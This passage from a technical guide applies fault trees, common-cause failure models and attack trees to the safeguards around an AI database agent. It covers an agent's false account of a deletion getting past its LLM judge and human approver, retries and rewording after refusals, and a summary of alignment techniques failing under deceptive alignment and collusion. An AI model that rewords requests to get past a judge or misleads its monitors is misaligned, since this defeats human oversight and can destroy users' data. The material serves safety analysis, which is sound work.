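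A program finds cut sets by following each route to "top event" and collecting the events answered "yes". Here that gives {M} and {w₀, s₀, j₀, h₀}. The sets found this way are not always minimal. If the first question were about w₀ and the second about M, one route would give {w₀, M}, although M alone is sufficient. *BDDs Strike Back* (Basgöze, Volk and colleagues, 2022) describes a standard correction, which removes from each "yes" branch any set that the "no" branch already covers.

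BDDs also simplify the probability calculation because their routes are mutually exclusive, so the probability of the top event is the sum of the probabilities of the routes that lead to it (*Modelling complexity in system safety*, 2025). If the basic events are independent, the diagram above gives an exact probability of P(M) + (1 − P(M))·P(w₀)·P(s₀)·P(j₀)·P(h₀).

The work of converting a tree depends heavily on the order of the questions. Ruijters and Stoelinga put it at linear in the best case and exponential in the worst. Even checking whether a given order is the best one is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for every large tree. In practice, BDDs usually outperform substitution. Basgöze and colleagues ran three programs on 215 trees, allowing five minutes and 30 gigabytes of memory per run. The trees from practical case studies (sprinkler systems, railway stations and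 a shipping lock) had up to 184 basic events, and the programs solved them within a second. The harder trees, some with more than 1,500 basic events, produced diagrams with over a million nodes, and some runs ran out of time or memory. For the larger diagrams, one program's version was sometimes less than a tenth the size of another's, mainly because it used a slightly different order.

Computing the minimal cut sets should be easily feasible for an agent deployment whose fault tree has a few dozen basic events. The company could recompute them whenever somebody changes a permission or an approval setting.

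### Path sets and what to prevent

Minimal cut sets show an attacker's or an accident's options. A defender needs the minimal path sets, which show what to prevent. The same algorithms find them if the analyst first forms the dual tree, by swapping every AND gate with an OR gate and replacing each event with its non-occurrence. The swap works because "not both" means "at least one does not". With M′ for "M does not occur":

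```
T  = (M + w₀·s₀·j₀·h₀)·(K + b₀)
T′ = M′·(w₀′ + s₀′ + j₀′ + h₀′) + K′·b₀′
```

Multiplying out gives five minimal path sets: {M, w₀}, {M, s₀}, {M, j₀}, {M, h₀} and {K, b₀}. Each of the first four requires the company to stop the agent from ever mistaking production for a test system and to make one other part reliable, such as the judge's handling of correctly described deletions. The fifth requires that the agent's key cannot delete backups and that the backups are readable, so the company can recover the data regardless of what the agent believed.

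That fifth path set appears only while K can vary. If K is fixed as true, K′ is impossible and {K, b₀} disappears, leaving four path sets that all require preventing M. The tree is therefore worth solving twice, once with the design conditions fixed to find the present weaknesses, and once with them free to see what a redesign could achieve.

Every minimal path set shares at least one event with every minimal cut set, so preventing every event in one path set blocks every route in the tree to the top event. Ruijters and Stoelinga suggest starting with short path sets for this reason. *Fast-MCS* (2026), an open-source program, computes cut sets from path sets by repeatedly picking the most frequent element and dividing the collection into sets with and without it. For the database agent with K fixed, it would pick M first, because M is in all four path sets.

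### Order, retries, feedback and memory

All these calculations treat a failure as a combination of faults and ignore when each fault happened. Agents act in sequences, so a plain fault tree leaves out several things that matter for them.

The order of events can decide the outcome. If a backup becomes unreadable before anyone restores the database, the data is lost permanently, but the same fault a day after the restoration does no harm. Careful wording can handle a simple case like this, for instance by defining b₀ as "the backups are unreadable when the company needs them".

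Retries are easy to overlook because the tree has one event for the judge's miss, however many attempts the agent makes. If the judge misses 10% of harmful requests (an illustrative figure) and attempts are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is 27% with three attempts and 88% with twenty. The event should be defined as "the judge allows at least one of the attempts in this run", and its probability should reflect the number of attempts the system permits.

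Feedback is harder to represent because a fault tree cannot contain a loop. When the judge refuses a command, the agent reads the refusal and may reword its request, so the judge's output influences the judge's next input. *Systems Analysis Programs for Hands-On Integrated Reliability Evaluations (SAPHIRE) Version 8* (Smith, Wood and colleagues, 2011), the technical reference for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's risk assessment software, describes a step that detects loops as errors. The analyst can unroll the loop into a first request, a refusal and a second request, but the tree grows with each round.

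Some states also outlast the step that created them. Suppose the database agent saves a note wrongly saying that a server is a test copy. The note could mislead every later run, including runs in which the agent would otherwise have classified the server correctly. A fault tree for one maintenance run can include "the agent's notes contain a false entry" as a basic event, but it can't show how such entries build up over months.

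### Dynamic fault trees

Dynamic fault trees add gates that depend on time. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe three:

- **Priority AND:** the output occurs only if the inputs occur in a stated order.
- **Spare:** a replacement takes over when the main component fails, and the output occurs when no replacement is left.
- **Functional dependency:** one trigger event makes several other events occur.

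Their example of why order matters is a system with a main unit, a backup unit and a switch that activates the backup. The system fails if both units fail, or if the switch fails before the main unit does. If the switch fails after it has activated the backup, its failure has no effect. The analysis therefore produces a list of cut sequences, which are cut sets that also specify the order of the failures.

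An analyst can replace a functional dependency gate by putting its trigger beneath an OR gate in each branch the trigger affects, provided nobody repairs components during the period in question. The database agent's tree already has M in this arrangement.

Solving a dynamic tree usually means converting it into a Markov model, which lists all the states the system can be in and the chances of moving between them. Each state records which faults have occurred and, where it matters, in what order. An example with three basic events in the survey by Ruijters and Stoelinga needs 16 states, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of events.

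Basgöze and colleagues reduce this computation by solving each time-dependent part separately, replacing it with a single basic event of the same probability, and using a BDD for the rest. This took less than a second on most of their 124 dynamic trees. But a part can be solved separately only if it shares no events with the rest of the tree. A model of the judge's retries would contain M, which also affects the agent and the approver, so the method would have to treat most of the database agent's tree as one block. The researchers also assume that components fail at constant rates. This assumption fits mechanical parts such as bearings better than it fits misjudgments, which depend more on the task than on how long the agent has been running.

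A plain fault tree is often enough for a first search. Ruijters and Stoelinga note that an analyst can replace the priority and spare gates with AND gates, and the functional dependencies with OR gates. Every real failure still contains one of the resulting cut sets, so the search does not miss any. It can produce false alarms, because some of those sets are harmless when their events occur in certain orders.

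### Explaining a failure that has happened

After an incident, investigators ask why it happened rather than what could go wrong. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) connects minimal cut sets to Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of causation. The theory's basic test is counterfactual. An investigator changes an event in the model, holds certain other things fixed, and checks whether the outcome changes. The theory has three definitions of a cause (original, updated and modified), which differ in what the investigator may hold fixed.

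Caltais and colleagues prove that, under the original and updated definitions of causation, every member of a minimal cut set whose events all occurred is a cause. Under the modified definition, the causes are the minimal path sets of the part of the tree that failed, so a single cause can consist of several events.

Suppose that, in the database agent example, M occurs, the agent's key can delete the backups (K, again treated as an event), and the backups were unreadable anyway (b₀). The sets {M, K} and {M, b₀} have both occurred, so the first two definitions count M, K and b₀ as three causes. The modified definition gives two causes, M alone and K together with b₀. This is closer to what the company needs to know, because withdrawing the permission to delete backups would not have saved the data in this case.

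Whether an event counts as a cause can also depend on how the tree is drawn. Caltais and colleagues use the example of a canal lock in Utrecht that opens for migrating fish when members of the public, watching an underwater camera online, ring a virtual doorbell, or when the operator notices the fish directly. The lock stays shut if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both miss the fish. Suppose the electricity fails and the public misses the fish, but the operator is watching. Under the original definition, the public's lapse is not a cause in the obvious tree, but it is one in another tree with exactly the same minimal cut sets. Caltais and colleagues defend this dependence on the tree's structure because intermediate events represent real things that someone could intervene on. An investigator assigning responsibility might prefer the modified definition, which depends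 only on the logic.

Checking whether a given set of events is a cause takes polynomial time under the modified definition but is NP-complete under the other two. All three definitions require knowing which basic events occurred. For the database agent, the credential's settings would establish K, but the investigator would have to infer M from what the agent wrote about the server before deleting it.

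## Finding common causes behind separate safeguards

A minimal cut set of order four requires four faults to cause the top event, but a single cause can produce all four. Vesely and colleagues give two examples from power plants: an operator miscalibrates every sensor, or a broken steam line disables all the instruments in a control panel. If the fault tree has a separate basic event for each sensor, the Boolean algebra cannot reveal the connection, because no variable appears twice. The sensor failures then form a large cut set that looks very unlikely, even though one person's mistake can cause them all.

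For this reason, they treat the calculated probability of any cut set with two or more events as a best case. If a tree has no single points of failure, they would use its total probability mainly to compare designs, since the real probability of failure may be much higher.

### Drawing a shared cause or allowing for it

A common cause is one event or condition that makes several safeguards fail together. Analysts can model it explicitly or parametrically. In explicit modelling, the analyst gives the cause its own event and places it beneath every branch it affects, as with M in the second version of the database agent's tree. In parametric modelling, the analyst doesn't name the cause but assumes that some fraction of each safeguard's failures comes from shared causes, and includes that fraction in the calculation.

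Nuclear engineers face the same choice with digital control systems. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, distinguish between redundant copies of the software failing together for the same reason, which is a common-cause failure in the usual sense, and one control system causing several other components to fail. They recommend modelling the second case explicitly because the dependence is part of the design. By the same reasoning, a false description from the agent belongs in the tree as an event, because the judge and the approver both read it by design. A parameter is better suited to the unknown weaknesses that two LLM judges might share.

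Explicit modelling is more useful to engineers than a shared fraction because it names causes they can remove. Most trees need both, so the analyst must avoid counting a cause twice. If a company estimates the shared fraction from past failures that include M, and M is also an event in the tree, the total will be too high. Some plant models at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, have a similar problem. They put the same diesel generators in several overlapping groups, which can overestimate the risk.

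### Labelling the basic events

To search for shared causes that nobody has drawn, Vesely and colleagues label the basic events:

1. List the categories of shared cause.
2. Divide each category into specific elements. "Location", for instance, might become a list of rooms.
3. Label each basic event with the element that applies to it in each category.
4. Flag every minimal cut set whose events all have the same element in some category.
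5. Examine the flagged sets to decide which need action.

The sample list has 13 categories: manufacturer, location, earthquakes, floods, temperature, humidity, radiation, wear, damage from testing, damage from maintenance, operator actions, energy sources, and dirt. An event's name can include its labels. For example, "MV2-183" means manual valve 2, with element 1 in the first category, element 8 in the second, and element 3 in the third.

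Step 4 requires a match across the whole set because a cause that produces only some of the faults cannot bring about the top event by itself. The computer program COMCAN (1976) did this matching and could also require the components to be in the same place, which makes sense for causes such as grit or vibration. BACKFIRE (1977) allowed a component to have several locations, because pipes and cables pass through walls. An agent's text needs similar treatment because one sentence can end up in the judge's prompt, on the approver's screen and in the agent's notes for the next run. Its label should go on every event in which somebody relies on it.

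Vesely and colleagues describe the final screening as the most difficult and time-consuming step. Analysts may base it on past failures, calculation or engineering judgement. A shared label means only that a common cause is possible. Two pumps in one room have the same location label, but a flood would stop both only if it were deep enough.

The labels can also be used to keep large cut sets that a program would otherwise discard. Vesely and colleagues suggest computing only those that look susceptible to a common cause.

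### Categories for AI agents

Earthquakes and humidity matter little for an LLM judge, but some of the other categories have close counterparts in an agent deployment. Seven categories would suit the database agent, including the context window, which is the text a model can read at one time.

| Category | How it could make safeguards fail together |
|---|---|
| Base model | Two checks that run on one model misread a request in the same way |
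| Context window | A misleading passage affects every decision made in the same session |
| Description of the action | Several reviewers rely on the same false account |
| Credential | One key can both do the damage and disable a protection |
| Vendor | One company's training methods leave the same weakness in all its models |
| Configuration author | One team's misunderstanding ends up in several settings |
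| Reviewer's workload | One overloaded person performs several checks badly |

The first two categories are easy to confuse. A judge can run on the agent's base model but start with a fresh context window. It may have the agent's blind spots, but it has not read the misleading file that the agent opened earlier.

A different vendor is only weak evidence of independence. The NRC notes that a different manufacturer does not necessarily mean a different design, and that even dissimilar equipment may have the same maintenance and environment. In a 1998 common-cause failure at the Sequoyah nuclear plant, the packing that seals the pumps failed in both electric and turbine-driven pumps. Two LLM judges from different companies could have a similar problem if the same engineer wrote their instructions.

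This example shows what an analyst who stopped at the first version of the database agent's tree could find using the labels. With K true, that tree's only minimal cut set is {w, s, j, h}: the agent proposes the deletion, its self-check does not stop it, the judge allows it, and the human approves it. The labels below follow the earlier dependency table, with the added assumption that one company, V, supplies both models.

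| Category | w | s | j | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Model A | Model A | Model B | None |
| Context window | Agent's session | Agent's session | Judge's prompt | None |
| Description of the action | Agent's account | Agent's account | Agent's account | Agent's account |
| Credential | Maintenance key | None | None | Approval account |
| Vendor | V | V | V | None |
| Configuration author | Platform team | Platform team | Security team | Security team |
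| Reviewer's workload | None | None | None | Approver's queue |

Only the description of the action has the same label in all four columns. This shared label is enough to flag the set, even if the analyst has never thought of M. The analyst then asks what false account could get past all four safeguards, and "this is a test system" is an obvious candidate.

The vendor row does not count under the strict rule because only three of its four labels match. A weakness in V's models could still cause w, s and j together, so the disaster might need only that weakness and a mistake by the approver. The set of order four would then behave like one of order two. Analysts should probably also record partial matches like this, especially when the remaining safeguard is weak.

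The safeguards can still share a common cause after M is drawn as an event. The other minimal cut set, {w₀, s₀, j₀, h₀}, covers cases in which everyone knows that the target is production, but all four safeguards still depend on the agent's account of why the deletion is allowed. Suppose a developer mistakenly writes in a ticket that the company has moved its orders to a new database and no longer needs the old one. The agent concludes that it has permission, so it does not ask, and it repeats the claim to the judge and the approver. If both take the agent's word, the false ticket is another single point of failure and needs its own event. If the approver has to confirm the deletion with the database's owner, the false ticket alone cannot defeat all four safeguards.

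### The beta factor

For shared causes that remain unnamed, the simplest parametric model uses one number, the beta factor (β). This is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause shared with its redundant partners. Imagine that the company uses two LLM judges and a harmful command gets through only if both miss it. Each judge misses a harmful command with probability Q. The model divides this into a shared part and a separate part:

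Q = βQ + (1 − β)Q.

In fault tree terms, let C be a miss from the shared cause, and let I₁ and I₂ be the judges' separate misses. Both judges miss the command if (C + I₁)·(C + I₂) is true, which the rules for minimal cut sets reduce to C + I₁·I₂. C has probability βQ, and the two separate misses each have probability (1 − β)Q. This gives the joint miss rate, the share of harmful cases that every safeguard in the group fails to stop:

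joint miss rate = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

With illustrative values of Q = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the result is

0.1 × 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1)² = 0.01 + 0.0081 = 0.0181.

If the two judges' misses were independent, the probability that both miss would be 0.01. Here, the second judge misses about 18% of what the first one misses, rather than 10%. Adding the two terms double-counts the cases in which both occur, but correcting for this changes the answer only to 0.0180.

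The difference is much larger for bigger groups, where even a β of 0.1 removes most of the benefit of adding safeguards:

| Safeguards, each with Q = 0.1 | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0181 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0100 |

Adding more safeguards of this kind cannot bring the joint miss rate below βQ. Improving each safeguard doesn't remove the problem either. If two judges each miss only one harmful command in a thousand and β is still 0.1, about one in ten thousand gets past both, a hundred times the rate if their misses were independent.

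The model assumes that every group member has the same Q. This is reasonable for two similar LLM judges but not for a judge and a human approver. In Anthropic's study of planted commands, the judge missed 11% and the human testers approved about 86%. The NRC generally advises against grouping components that differ enough to need separate failure data, although it acknowledges this leaves out causes they still share. For a judge and a person, it is safer to draw the known shared causes explicitly and measure how often both miss the same command.

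Operators of US nuclear plants have mostly replaced the beta factor with more detailed models. The NRC still considers it useful when information about common causes is limited or unavailable, as it usually is for AI agents.

### Groups of three or more

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause defeats every member of the group. With three judges, a shared cause might defeat only two. The alpha-factor model, which the NRC uses, has a separate parameter for each number of components that fail together. In a group of m components, αₖ is the share of recorded failure events in which exactly k of them failed:

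αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ),

where nₖ is the number of events with k failures.

Take an invented record of 100 failure events in a group of three judges. One judge failed in 90 events, two failed in 7, and all three failed in 3, so α₁ = 0.90, α₂ = 0.07 and α₃ = 0.03. If any one judge can stop a harmful command, the probability that the command gets past all three is

(α₁Q)³ + (3/2)(α₁Q)(α₂Q) + α₃Q.

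The first term covers three separate misses. The second covers a shared miss by two judges combined with a separate miss by the third, and the last covers a shared miss by all three. The 3/2 arises because there are three possible pairs, each with a shared-miss probability of ½α₂Q. The half is there because each judge belongs to two pairs. (This version of the formula assumes that engineers test the components at staggered times.)

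With Q = 0.1, the terms are 0.000729, 0.000945 and 0.003, for a total of about 0.0047. If the judges failed independently, the total would be 0.001. In this record, 10% of each judge's failure probability comes from shared causes, so β is 0.1. With that β, the beta-factor model gives 0.0107, more than twice the alpha-factor result, because it treats every shared miss by two judges as a miss by all three.

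### How nuclear regulators estimate the parameters

Alpha factors come from counts of real failures. US nuclear plants report failures to an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and Idaho National Laboratory reviews the reports to identify common-cause events. The NRC counts 341 of these events between 1989 and 2021. Because many types of equipment have had only a few common-cause events, analysts begin with an estimate from a broad set of components and adjust it using the record for a particular component and type of failure. For the current parameters, the initial estimate uses events from 1997–2015 and the adjustment uses data from 2006–2020.

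The choice of starting estimate matters a great deal. Ma and colleagues found that starting values for pumps and generators were about 40–70% lower than the average for all equipment, while those for strainers, which filter debris from water, were two to three times higher. Starting values for environmental causes, such as debris and temperature, were also two to three times higher than the average for all causes. A company that borrowed a β from pumps for its LLM judges would have little reason to trust the result.

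Common-cause events have also become rarer, falling from 164 in 1997–2001 to 13 in 2017–2020. This is good for the plants but leaves less data for the estimates, and Ma and colleagues say a new method may be necessary.

Failure records can also hide a dangerous cause that has seldom occurred. The NRC gives the example of a design fault that would strongly affect several components but rarely appears in the data, so estimates understate its effect. A misjudgment that defeats every safeguard once in a million runs would pose the same problem.

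After one safeguard fails, testing the others reveals little about whether they share a cause of failure. The NRC does not accept a successful test of a failed component's partner as proof that the two could not have failed together. Even when components share a cause of failure, they usually don't fail together, so the partner would normally pass. Likewise, if one judge misses a deletion and the other blocks the same command in a test, the company has learned little about whether the two judges are independent in general.

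### Why agents have no comparable record

No comparable public record exists for AI agents, and more reports of disasters would not create one. An alpha factor is a ratio, so estimating it also requires counts of the failures that other safeguards caught. If the judge misses a deletion and the approver refuses it, no data is lost and the company has little reason to report it. Published incidents therefore tend to be those in which every safeguard failed. An analyst who used only those incidents would conclude that safeguards nearly always fail together, whatever the true rate.

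Private logs are better but still incomplete. The database agent's approver sees only the commands that the judge allowed, so the logs cannot show how often the approver would have missed the ones the judge blocked. Somebody also has to decide which approved commands were harmful, and a harmful deletion that nobody notices for months will look like a correct approval until then.

The components change quickly too. The nuclear estimates pool 15 years of data on equipment such as pumps and valves, but a company may replace its agent's model several times a year. Even a new prompt can change which causes of failure the safeguards share.

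Anyone pooling data from several companies would also have to decide whether two judges that run on the same model with different instructions count as the same component. Nuclear analysts have not fully settled the equivalent question for hardware. The NRC says no current guidance explains when a difference in manufacturer is enough to put similar components in separate groups.

### Shared failures among alignment techniques

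Researchers can reason about which safeguards share weaknesses even without failure records. Dung and Mai do this for techniques meant to make AI systems safe through training or design. They exclude monitoring, so their study does not cover LLM judges or human approval of individual actions, and is closer to a common-cause study of research strategies.

They chose seven techniques:

- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs.
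- **Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF)** uses ratings from another AI, which follows written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation** has a weaker supervisor train a more capable model.
- **Debate** has two AIs argue opposing sides before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering** finds and alters internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty.
- **Scientist AI** is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
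- **Iterated amplification** has a person divide hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the results.

They used published research and their own arguments to consider seven conditions in which each technique might fail. In the first, safety costs more than developers will pay. In the others, AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly; models learn early in training to fake good behaviour; AI systems collude; training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes broad misbehaviour; checking an answer is not much easier than producing it; or a model generalises dangerously from its safety training.

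The table below gives their judgements. "Yes" means the condition creates a non-negligible chance of failure, and a question mark means the answer is unclear.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Faking | Collusion | Narrow training | Checking | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
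| Debate | ? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | ? | No | ? | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

An analyst can read this table like the labels on a cut set. RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share five weaknesses, and the rows for RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are identical. Dung and Mai attribute much of this overlap to the training process all three rely on, in which a model first learns from a large body of text and is then trained further on examples and feedback. Two companies that use this process could therefore produce models with similar weaknesses, which is another reason not to treat a change of vendor as proof of independence.

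They consider debate and representation engineering a promising pair because, for almost every condition, at least one of the two is resistant. But both depend on safety training generalising well, as do all the techniques except Scientist AI, so poor generalisation could be a common cause of failure for the pair. It is also still unclear whether debate works in practice.

Some of the judgements in Dung and Mai's 2025 preprint differ between its table and its text. In the table, iterated amplification is safe from faking and collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. They also list the effect of extreme capabilities on Scientist AI as unclear in the table but as a failure mode in the text. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four weaknesses instead of two, which undermines their conclusion that it is one of the two techniques with the fewest.

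The choice of conditions also affects the result. Dung and Mai looked for general conditions that might affect many techniques, since these are the most dangerous for a layered approach. A longer list with more specialised weaknesses would make the techniques look less alike without making them any safer. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and say both lists are incomplete.

They also argue that a technique with unusual weaknesses can be worth more than a more reliable one that fails alongside the others. The beta factor shows when this is true. Suppose an existing technique fails 10% of the time. Adding another that is equally reliable but has a β of 0.5 gives a joint failure rate of 5.25%. Adding one that fails 30% of the time, but independently, gives 3%. If β were 0.1, the more reliable technique would be better, at 1.81%. The table's yes-or-no answers cannot settle the choice,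 because they show where failures might overlap but not how often.

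## Fault trees in software safety and security

Software does not wear out as a pump seal does, and a program given the same input in the same state does the same thing every time. When it fails, some condition has triggered a flaw that was there from the start. NASA's *Software Fault Tree Analysis* gives the example of an air traffic control program that had a very good record in the United States but made no provision for both east and west longitudes. When engineers tried to use it in Britain, the map folded in half at the Greenwich meridian.

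The useful basic event here is a condition that triggers the flaw. The program receives positions on both sides of the meridian, which is certain to happen in Britain. "The program fails" would be useless as a basic event, and so would a failure rate from the American record.

A second copy of the program would not have helped, since both copies would have received the same coordinates. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* describes two remedies, data diversity and design diversity, which both aim to avoid running identical software on identical inputs. They typically add only limited independence.

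Unlike ordinary programs, language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a mistake on one run and not on the next. The basic event should still name the condition that can lead to the mistake, such as an inventory entry that wrongly marks a production server as a test system, because an engineer can look for that condition and correct it.

### Working back through the code

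In the early 1980s Nancy Leveson and Peter Harvey extended fault trees to program code, in a method called software fault tree analysis. *Building safe software* (Leveson, 1986) divides a program's incorrect states into those that are unsafe and those that are incorrect but safe. The analysis tries to show only that the program can never reach an unsafe state, which is a narrower aim than proving the program correct.

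The analyst first draws an ordinary fault tree for the whole system, including the people. In Leveson's example of a hospital monitor, the top event is a patient getting the wrong treatment. The causes include a doctor who sets the wrong limits, a nurse who does not respond to an alarm, and a computer that fails to raise one. Where a branch reaches the software, the analyst assumes the program has just produced the dangerous output, then works back statement by statement to find what must have been true beforehand. If every route ends in a contradiction, the program cannot produce that output. If a route leads back to an input, the analyst has found the condition that triggers the hazard.

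NASA illustrates this with a few lines of code, slightly simplified here:

```
while B > X:
    B := B − 1
    Z := Z + 10
output Z
```

Suppose that any output above 100 is dangerous. If B starts above X, the loop runs B − X times and adds 10 each time, so the hazard occurs exactly when the starting values satisfy

Z + 10·(B − X) > 100.

With Z = 50, B = 8 and X = 2, for instance, the program outputs 110. If B does not start above X, the loop never runs, so the hazard occurs only if Z is already above 100. The programmer can add an assertion, a line that checks for these conditions before the loop and takes corrective action if they hold.

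NASA describes two applications, both to small programs. One was the control program of a spacecraft called FIREWHEEL, which had about 1,200 lines and had already been tested extensively. The analysis found that an unanticipated environmental hazard could have led to the loss of the craft. The other was the shutdown software of a Canadian nuclear plant, which had about 6,000 lines. The analysts found no errors, but they used the results to decide where to add assertions. The analysis took three work months, whereas full functional verification of the same software took 30 work years. NASA doubts that the effort would stay so low for larger programs.

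*Software fault trees and weakest preconditions*, a critique from 1993, objects that the standard templates for program statements cover only errors of logic, leaving out causes such as a faulty compiler or corrupted memory. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, argues more broadly that fault tree analysis overlooks flawed requirements, harmful interactions between components, and software errors. The notation does not exclude such causes, but an analyst who asks only which component broke will miss the interactions that spread the database agent's M, in which the judge and the approver both follow their rules. This matters because, according to Leveson, safety engineers who studied real accidents blamed poor design foresight and specification errors more than anything else.

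In an agent deployment, this kind of analysis suits the ordinary code around the model. NASA requires a programming language with well-defined semantics, and a language model's weights contain no statements to trace back through. The analyst can stop at the model's output and treat it as an input that might be anything. Tracing back from "a delete command runs on a production server" would then lead through the database agent's permission rules, which allow the command without checking which server it addresses. The analyst can find that gap without knowing why the model would propose the deletion.

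### An intrusion as the top event

In *A Software Fault Tree Approach to Requirements Analysis*, Helmer, Wong and colleagues (2002) put a deliberate break-in at the top of the tree to design an intrusion detection system, which is software that watches a network for signs of attack. The system used mobile agents, small programs unrelated to language models that collect and compare data across several computers. Helmer and colleagues started with the intrusion and worked back to the data needed to detect it. Designers of earlier systems tended to start with available data and look for intrusions in it, which made it hard to know what other data they needed.

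A single tree for every intrusion would have been huge, so they divided an intrusion into seven stages and gave each a subtree:

1. Finding potential targets
2. Identifying their weaknesses
3. Getting in
4. Gaining control of the machine
5. Securing a way back in
6. Taking or altering data
7. Using the machine to attack others

They left the sixth stage for later work because its events, such as copying files, look like normal use. An analyst would have the same difficulty with the database agent, whose job is to delete databases.

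Each minimal cut set is one attack scenario, and its basic events show what the detection system has to watch. The researchers traced two known intrusions through the stages. For one of them, the system had to watch two network services and compare the results to tell whether somebody had attempted the attack and whether it had worked.

Blocking any one event in a minimal cut set prevents that scenario, so the team also looked for the best place to intervene, informally comparing the options by software complexity and disruption to legitimate users. The best option was to close one connection between two servers. Intervening elsewhere would have been too difficult, blocked legitimate work, or come too late.

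Some steps, such as passive eavesdropping, leave no trace on the victim's systems. Marking them on the tree shows which intrusions will be hard to detect. The database agent's M is similarly hard to detect, since a false belief changes nothing outside the model until the agent acts on it or writes it down. A monitor has to look for the resulting description or command.

The study also changed the purpose of the tree. Engineers normally use a fault tree to make the top event impossible or very rare. Helmer and colleagues expected intrusions to happen, because widely used systems had known flaws, and aimed for a detection system in which the top event "never occurs undetected". This aim is sensible when harm develops in stages or can be reversed. For the database agent, an alarm just after the deletion helps only if the backups survive, and the agent's key can delete those too, so detection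 would have to come before the command runs.

Helmer and colleagues report no detection rate and no comparison with a system designed without fault trees, so their study is evidence that the approach is workable but not that it is better. Their trees cover only known intrusions that follow the stages, and the system raised many false alarms when it lacked details of the particular network. The AND gates also accept events in any order, although many attacks work only in a specific order.

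### Attack trees

Security engineers more often use attack trees, which have an attacker's goal at the top and the possible steps toward it at the bottom. *DAG-based attack and defense modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2014) traces graphical models of attacks back to the "threat logic trees" that Weiss introduced in 1991, which closely resemble fault trees. The best-known account of attack trees is by the security specialist Bruce Schneier.

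*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of opening a safe. A thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for a faulty installation. These are alternatives, so they meet at an OR gate. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, the thief must both listen to a conversation and get the owner to mention the combination, so those steps meet at an AND gate. The analyst can mark each step as possible or impossible, or give it a cost. An OR gate takes the cost of its cheapest input, and an AND gate adds the costs of its inputs.

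In one version of the example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the safe's owner pays that person enough to raise the necessary bribe to $80,000, the thief can switch to threats, so the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000. An attacker can respond to a repair by switching routes, which does not happen with accidents, so a repair that removes most of the accidental risk may do much less against an attacker.

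The costs are also meaningless unless the analyst knows something about the attackers. Schneier points out that organised criminals can afford expensive attacks and may accept the risk of prison, while bored graduate students usually won't resort to bribery or blackmail.

*Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees* (Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga, 2021) finds that the basic versions of the two methods have similar structures and similar qualitative analysis, so an analyst can find an attack tree's minimal cut sets with the algorithms already described. The risk calculations differ. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) explains that an OR gate combines the probabilities of all its inputs in a fault tree but takes the highest one in an attack tree. For example, if two independent alternatives have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, a fault tree gives 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.06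 = 0.44. An attack tree gives 0.3, on the assumption that the attacker tries only the better option.

Attack steps also differ from component failures in that an attacker can repeat a step any number of times, while a broken component cannot break again until it is repaired. In *A Preliminary Application of Generalized Fault Trees to Security*, Codetta-Raiteri found that this repetition gives the model infinitely many states, so he estimated the results by simulation. He had to choose the rates of the attack steps arbitrarily.

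*A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (2025) includes an attack tree whose minimum cost is either $110 or $100, depending on how one reads it, and *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) finds several incompatible definitions in the literature. Such differences can arise when a step appears in two branches of an AND gate. Adding up the branches counts the step's cost twice, although an attacker may have to pay it only once. Counting it twice is the same error as giving M four names, except that here it makes the system look more expensive to attack.

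### Accidents and attacks in one tree

The database agent could mistake production for a test system because someone forgot to update the inventory or because someone falsified it. Both causes belong beneath M, joined by an OR gate. Steiner and Liggesmeyer, in *Combination of Safety and Security Analysis* (2013), developed this idea for component fault trees, in which each component has its own small tree whose outputs can feed into other trees. They search the finished tree for events that an attacker could also cause, especially at communication interfaces, and add the attack as an alternative cause.

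Steiner and Liggesmeyer use the example of an adaptive cruise control system, with a crash into the vehicle ahead as the top event. The tree has 82 minimal cut sets. They say that 14 of these contain one event, but their breakdown gives 16: two accidents and 14 attacks. By either count, a tree that covered only accidents would omit most of the single points of failure.

One of the two accidental single points of failure is a wrong value for the speed of the vehicle ahead. The car receives this speed by radio and uses it without checking it, so one wrong reading is enough to cause a crash. The distance to the vehicle ahead arrives through the same antenna, but the car also measures it with its own sensor, so a wrong distance reading causes a crash only if it coincides with a second fault or attack.

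Attack events need a different kind of rating from accidents. Engineers can estimate how often a sensor fails, but companies rarely publish successful attacks, and an attacker's motives and tools change. The steps of an attack are not independent either. Someone who completes one step will almost certainly try the next, so multiplying their probabilities would make the attack look far too unlikely. Steiner and Liggesmeyer therefore rate attack steps as low, medium or high and keep probabilities for accidents:

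| Gate | Accidents, if independent | Attack steps |
|---|---|---|
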